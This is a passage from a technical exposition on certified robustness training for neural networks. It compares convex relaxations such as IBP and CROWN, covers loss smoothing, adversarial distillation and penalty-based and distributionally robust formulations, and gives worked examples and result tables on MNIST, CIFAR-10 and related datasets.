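At $w=0.5$ this is 0.625, while the true margin is 1. The gap comes from fixing the multiplier in advance. The triangle doesn't cause it, since its lowest point is $z=0$ and the full linear program would return 1. With more units, the triangles themselves lose accuracy. If two units both receive $x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, their outputs are always equal, but at $x=0$ the triangles allow one unit to output 0.5 and the other 0.

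The inner problem is now convex, but the outer one is not. The logistic loss of the certified margin is 0.31 at $w=-1$ and $w=1$, but 0.47 at $w=0$. The maximum rule doesn't apply because the triangles depend on the weights through $l$ and $u$.

What the bound does provide is a guarantee. The table gives error rates in per cent under l-infinity attacks of radius 0.1.

| Data | Training | Unchanged inputs | PGD attack | Certified upper bound |
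|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| MNIST | On the bound | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | On the bound | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |

The true robust error of the second MNIST network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, whatever the attack. The bound is useless for the ordinary networks, so training has to make a network both robust and easy to certify. For MNIST, this training took about five hours on one graphics processor. It required between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training, because computing the limits takes a pass for every input coordinate and every unit that can switch.

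### Looser bounds often train better

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes much less computation. It keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value and propagates these intervals through the network. For a linear layer with weights $W$, the centre of the interval is multiplied by $W$ and its half-width by $|W|$. IBP does not account for units sharing an input, so in the example with two identical units it allows a difference of 1, twice what the triangles allow.

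*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested the expectation that tighter bounds train better networks. It trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations at radius 0.3. It measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
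|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, intervals at units that can switch) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP limits inside the network | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also came first in almost every other comparison, across four datasets. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the CROWN and IBP hybrid reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

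hBox ended up three points behind IBP, and the reason must be that gradient descent found worse weights for it. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, and a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many examples at every setting of the weights, so its best setting can't be worse. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem.

They blame two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights. One is discontinuity. CROWN uses the upper edge of the triangle, but for the lower side it picks either $z\ge0$ or $z\ge t$, whichever leaves the smaller area. In the one-unit network, the choice flips at $w=0$:

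| $w$ | Exact margin and IBP | Wong and Kolter | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

CROWN's certified margin drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ passes zero, and the slope on either side does not indicate the drop. hBox's lower bound also has jumps. For the difference of two identical units, it goes from $-2$ to 0 when the units stop switching.

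The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the distance the first layer's weights move along the gradient. Between its kinks, the IBP bound is linear in that distance. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, because each unit that can switch contributes a factor $u/(u-l)$. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case, and ratios of high-degree polynomials can have many local optima. Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous, so it has only the sensitivity problem.

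A controlled experiment supports the view that discontinuity hurts training. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval in IBP by a fixed amount and got 80.0% certified accuracy. They then made the widening depend on the weights through a rounding rule, which made the bounds strictly tighter but introduced jumps. Accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to 57.0% with very many despite the tighter bounds. Similarly, in attempts to repair CROWN and its relatives, removing one defect usually made another worse, and no repaired version beat IBP.

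### Averaging over the weights

If tighter bounds do worse because their objective is jagged, smoothing it should let them outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at $w$ with its average over weights $w+\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is normal noise. As long as the loss doesn't grow too fast, this average is infinitely differentiable, even where the loss jumps. The noise level $\sigma$ must be large enough to remove spurious local minima but small enough to preserve the true minimum.

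The average takes too much computation to evaluate exactly. One of their methods, PGPE, estimates its slope without computing gradients, by comparing the loss at $w+\sigma\zeta$ and $w-\sigma\zeta$ for many random directions $\zeta$. They used this on a small convolutional network and certified all the results with the same near-exact verifier, so differences in certification can't explain the ranking. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

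| Data and radius | IBP, gradient | CROWN, gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, the tighter bound, CROWN, beats IBP in every row. But IBP training without smoothing is still the best method at the two larger radii, and smoothing made CROWN slightly worse at 8/255.

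PGPE is too slow for larger networks, so Balauca and colleagues also average the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation for training. This estimate misses jumps, and they acknowledge that it fails for discontinuous losses. For CROWN's margin in the one-unit network, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $w=0$, the averaged gradients give a slope of $+0.5$, while the slope of the smoothed margin is about $-3.5$. Even so, on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, CROWN trained this way reached 59.3% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, against 56.4% for a leading IBP-based method. Either the jumps matter less in larger networks than the theory suggests, or the noise helps in some other way.

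### Certified training in 2026

The strongest current methods for ReLU networks have given up on training with a true upper bound. They minimise a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss on PGD examples}\;+\;\alpha\times\text{IBP loss},$$

in which one term lies below the robust loss and the other above it. The mixture is neither kind of bound, so a low training loss proves nothing. The certificate comes afterwards from a separate verifier, which splits the units that can switch into cases. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the PGD term. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the network to match, on attacked inputs, the probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on the unchanged ones.

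| Data and radius | IBP alone | Best earlier ReLU method | AD-CERT | AD-CERT, unchanged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 93.98% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.60% | 65.08% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.52% | 35.84% | 53.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 27.88% | 28.19% | 40.06% |

The first three numeric columns are certified accuracies. At small radii the mixtures gain eight or nine points over IBP alone, but at 8/255 they gain almost nothing. The gains over the previous best are at most half a point, and two sets of AD-CERT results for the same CIFAR-10 settings differ by 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the ranking of the top methods is somewhat uncertain.

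The teacher at 8/255 classifies 73.6% of unchanged images correctly and withstands AutoAttack on 42.0%, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network withstands AutoAttack on 36.7% and is certified on 35.8%, a gap of less than a point. Training it to be verifiable causes a much larger loss, lowering accuracy on unchanged images by 20 points.

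Networks built so that their output can't change faster than their input avoid relaxations. One of these, SortNet, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this setting out of its comparison of recent gains because these methods have been the undisputed leaders there.

### Charging the adversary for distance

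A penalty changes the inner problem in a different way. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary move an input as far as it likes, at a price $\gamma$. With a quadratic charge, the loss on one example becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(w)=\max_\delta\Big\{\ell_\delta(w)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input. Call the expression in braces $h(\delta)$. The loss contributes at most $K\|\delta-\delta'\|_2^2$ to the product below, and the charge contributes exactly $-\gamma\|\delta-\delta'\|_2^2$, so

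$$\big(\nabla h(\delta)-\nabla h(\delta')\big)\cdot(\delta-\delta')\;\le\;-(\gamma-K)\,\|\delta-\delta'\|_2^2.$$

If $\gamma>K$, the slope of $h$ falls steadily along every line, so $h$ is strongly concave. It therefore has a single maximum, and gradient ascent shrinks the distance to it by a constant factor at each step. This makes the adversary's problem easy even for a deep network.

The outer problem improves too. The charge doesn't depend on the weights, so $\phi_\gamma$ is convex in $w$ whenever every $\ell_\delta$ is, by the maximum rule. For any network, the kinks disappear. Let the weight gradient change by at most $L_w$ per unit of weight and $L_x$ per unit of input. When the weights move by a distance $s$, the peak moves by at most $L_xs/(\gamma-K)$, so the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ changes by at most

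$$\Big(L_w+\frac{L_x^2}{\gamma-K}\Big)s.$$

Unlike the bound for the exact robust loss, this one shrinks to zero with $s$.

The penalized loss has no kinks, so the standard theory of smooth functions applies. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient after $T$ stochastic steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$, plus $2L_x^2e/(\gamma-K)$ if the attack stops within $e$ of its maximum. We cannot control $e$ with the exact robust loss, but with the penalty a few more ascent steps make it as small as desired. Their training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

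### What the price buys

In the one-weight example, with $x=y=1$ and squared loss, $K=2w^2$. For $\gamma>2w^2$ the best change is $\delta=2w(w-1)/(\gamma-2w^2)$, and

$$\phi_\gamma(w)=\frac{\gamma\,(w-1)^2}{\gamma-2w^2}.$$

With $\gamma=20$, the adversary moves the input by 0.097 at $w=1.5$ and by 0.026 at $w=0.5$. At $w=1$ the loss is 0 and the adversary does not move the input, which removes the kink there. If $\gamma$ is below $2w^2$, the adversary's gain exceeds the penalty at any distance and the loss is infinite.

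A duality theorem connects the price to a budget. Consider an adversary that moves the whole data distribution, with the average charge $\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$ at most $\rho$. The largest expected loss it can cause is

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \Big\{\gamma\rho+\text{average of }\phi_\gamma(w)\Big\}.$$

Every $\gamma$ therefore gives a certified upper bound. For the single data point, setting $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$ and choosing the best price for each weight gives $(|w-1|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$, the exact robust loss, kink included. The best price is

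$$\gamma=2w^2+\frac{2|w|\,|w-1|}{\varepsilon}.$$

As the model approaches a perfect fit, the penalty weight that matches the worst case at a fixed radius falls to $2w^2$, where strong concavity ends. The exact worst case is then at the limit of what the method can handle, and any fixed penalty weight above $2w^2$ gives up some protection near a perfect fit.

For other models, requiring $\gamma > K$ limits how far the adversary can move an input. At the adversary's optimum, $\gamma\delta$ equals the input gradient, so if that gradient is never longer than $G$, no input moves further than $G/\gamma$, which is less than $G/K$. Networks with sharply curved losses have a large $K$ and get protection only against small changes. ReLU networks have no finite $K$, because the penalty can't flatten an upward kink in the loss, however large $\gamma$ is. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth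 activations, and they claim only small to moderate robustness. Their certificate bounds an average over the data, and the adversary may use its whole budget on a few examples. Wong and Kolter remark that it is unclear how to turn this into a guarantee at a fixed radius for each input.

### Smoothing the maximum inside the ball

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, object that Sinha's method is unsuited to large perturbations. They keep the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and smooth the maximum itself. Instead of one change, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the ball, and pays $\eta$ times the divergence (a measure of difference) between that distribution and the uniform one. With the entropic, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence, the best response has a formula: it gives each change a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_\delta(w)/\eta}$.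 The resulting loss is

$$\psi_\eta(w)=\eta\,\ln\Big(\text{average over the ball of } e^{\ell_\delta(w)/\eta}\Big).$$

No concavity in $\delta$ is necessary. For any fixed distribution the adversary's average loss is convex in $w$ if every $\ell_\delta$ is, so $\psi_\eta$ is convex in the same cases as the exact robust loss. Its best response is also unique, which removes the ties that spoil Danskin's theorem. In the one-weight example at $w=1$, with radius 0.1, the smoothed loss runs from the average over random noise up to the true maximum:

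| $\eta$ | Smoothed loss at $w=1$ |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 |
| 0.001 | 0.0071 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| Limit as $\eta\to0$ | 0.01 |

The gradient is a weighted average over the ball, and an algorithm has to estimate it from random points. A small sample gives a biased estimate because the weights involve a ratio of averages. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation with a multilevel scheme that usually draws few points and occasionally many, with corrections that keep the bias as low as if it always drew many.

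For losses that are convex in the weights, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\rho^2$ random draws, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\rho$ of the minimum of the smoothed objective. For nonconvex losses with the entropic penalty, it needs on the order of $1/\rho^4$ draws to reach a point that is stationary to accuracy $\rho$. Neither count grows with the number of training examples, and both are close to the best possible.

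These rates are for the smoothed problem at a fixed $\eta$, and in high dimension a small $\eta$ is hard to use. Suppose the loss on an MNIST image is linear in the input, with equal slopes for all 784 pixels. Under an l-infinity attack, the best of 1,000 random points in the box raises the loss by only about 7% as much as the worst corner does. An estimate built from those points misses the rest of that increase, however small $\eta$ is. For images, a scheme that draws its points uniformly therefore trains against something closer to random noise than to the worst case, unless it draws an enormous number of them.

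### One adversary for each point or one for the whole dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation studies an adversary that moves the data distribution under a shared budget. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) relate it to adversarial training for linear regression in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. Their adversary may change the inputs as long as the $p$-th power mean of the distances moved is at most $\varepsilon$. With $p=\infty$, no point may move further than $\varepsilon$, which gives the usual perturbation set. With $p=2$, the root mean square of the distances is at most $\varepsilon$, as in Sinha's formulation.

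For squared loss and every $p$ from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst expected loss equals

$$\max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2,\qquad t_i\ge0,\quad \Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$. This is adversarial training with a separate radius $t_i$ for each example, chosen by the adversary. For fixed radii the sum is convex in $w$, and the constraint on them doesn't involve $w$, so the objective is convex for every such $p$.

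At $p=\infty$ the adversary sets every $t_i=\varepsilon$, and the two problems are identical at all weights. At $p=2$, the triangle inequality for root mean squares shows that the adversary does best with radii proportional to the errors, which gives

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Minimising this is the square-root lasso when the dual norm is the l1 norm. When both squares are expanded, the objective differs from adversarial training only in the middle term, which contains the root mean square error instead of the average absolute error. The two objectives are therefore equal at nonzero weights only when all the errors have the same size. If two examples have errors of 0 and 1, $\|w\|_*=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, adversarial training gives a loss of 1.25. The adversary with a shared budget leaves the first example unchanged and moves the second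 by 0.71, which gives a loss of 1.46.

The objectives can have the same minimiser even where they differ. Below a threshold radius, the minimum-norm interpolator is optimal for every $p$, not just for adversarial training. The threshold is the same for all $p>2$, and at $p=2$ it is at least as high. At large radii zero weights are optimal, and with a shared budget this happens at a smaller radius. For the two training points used earlier, $(1,0)$ with target 1 and $(0,1)$ with target 0.2, zero weights become optimal at a radius of 0.83 for adversarial training and 0.69 for the square-root lasso.

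The correspondence fails for $p<2$. If the adversary moves a tiny share of the data a distance $D$, the squared loss on that share grows like $D^2$ but the transport cost grows only like $D^p$. The adversary can stay within budget by shrinking the share as $D$ grows, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite at any nonzero weights. For $p$ between 2 and infinity, repeated ridge regression still solves the adversarial problem, with one extra step in each round to update the radii $t_i$.
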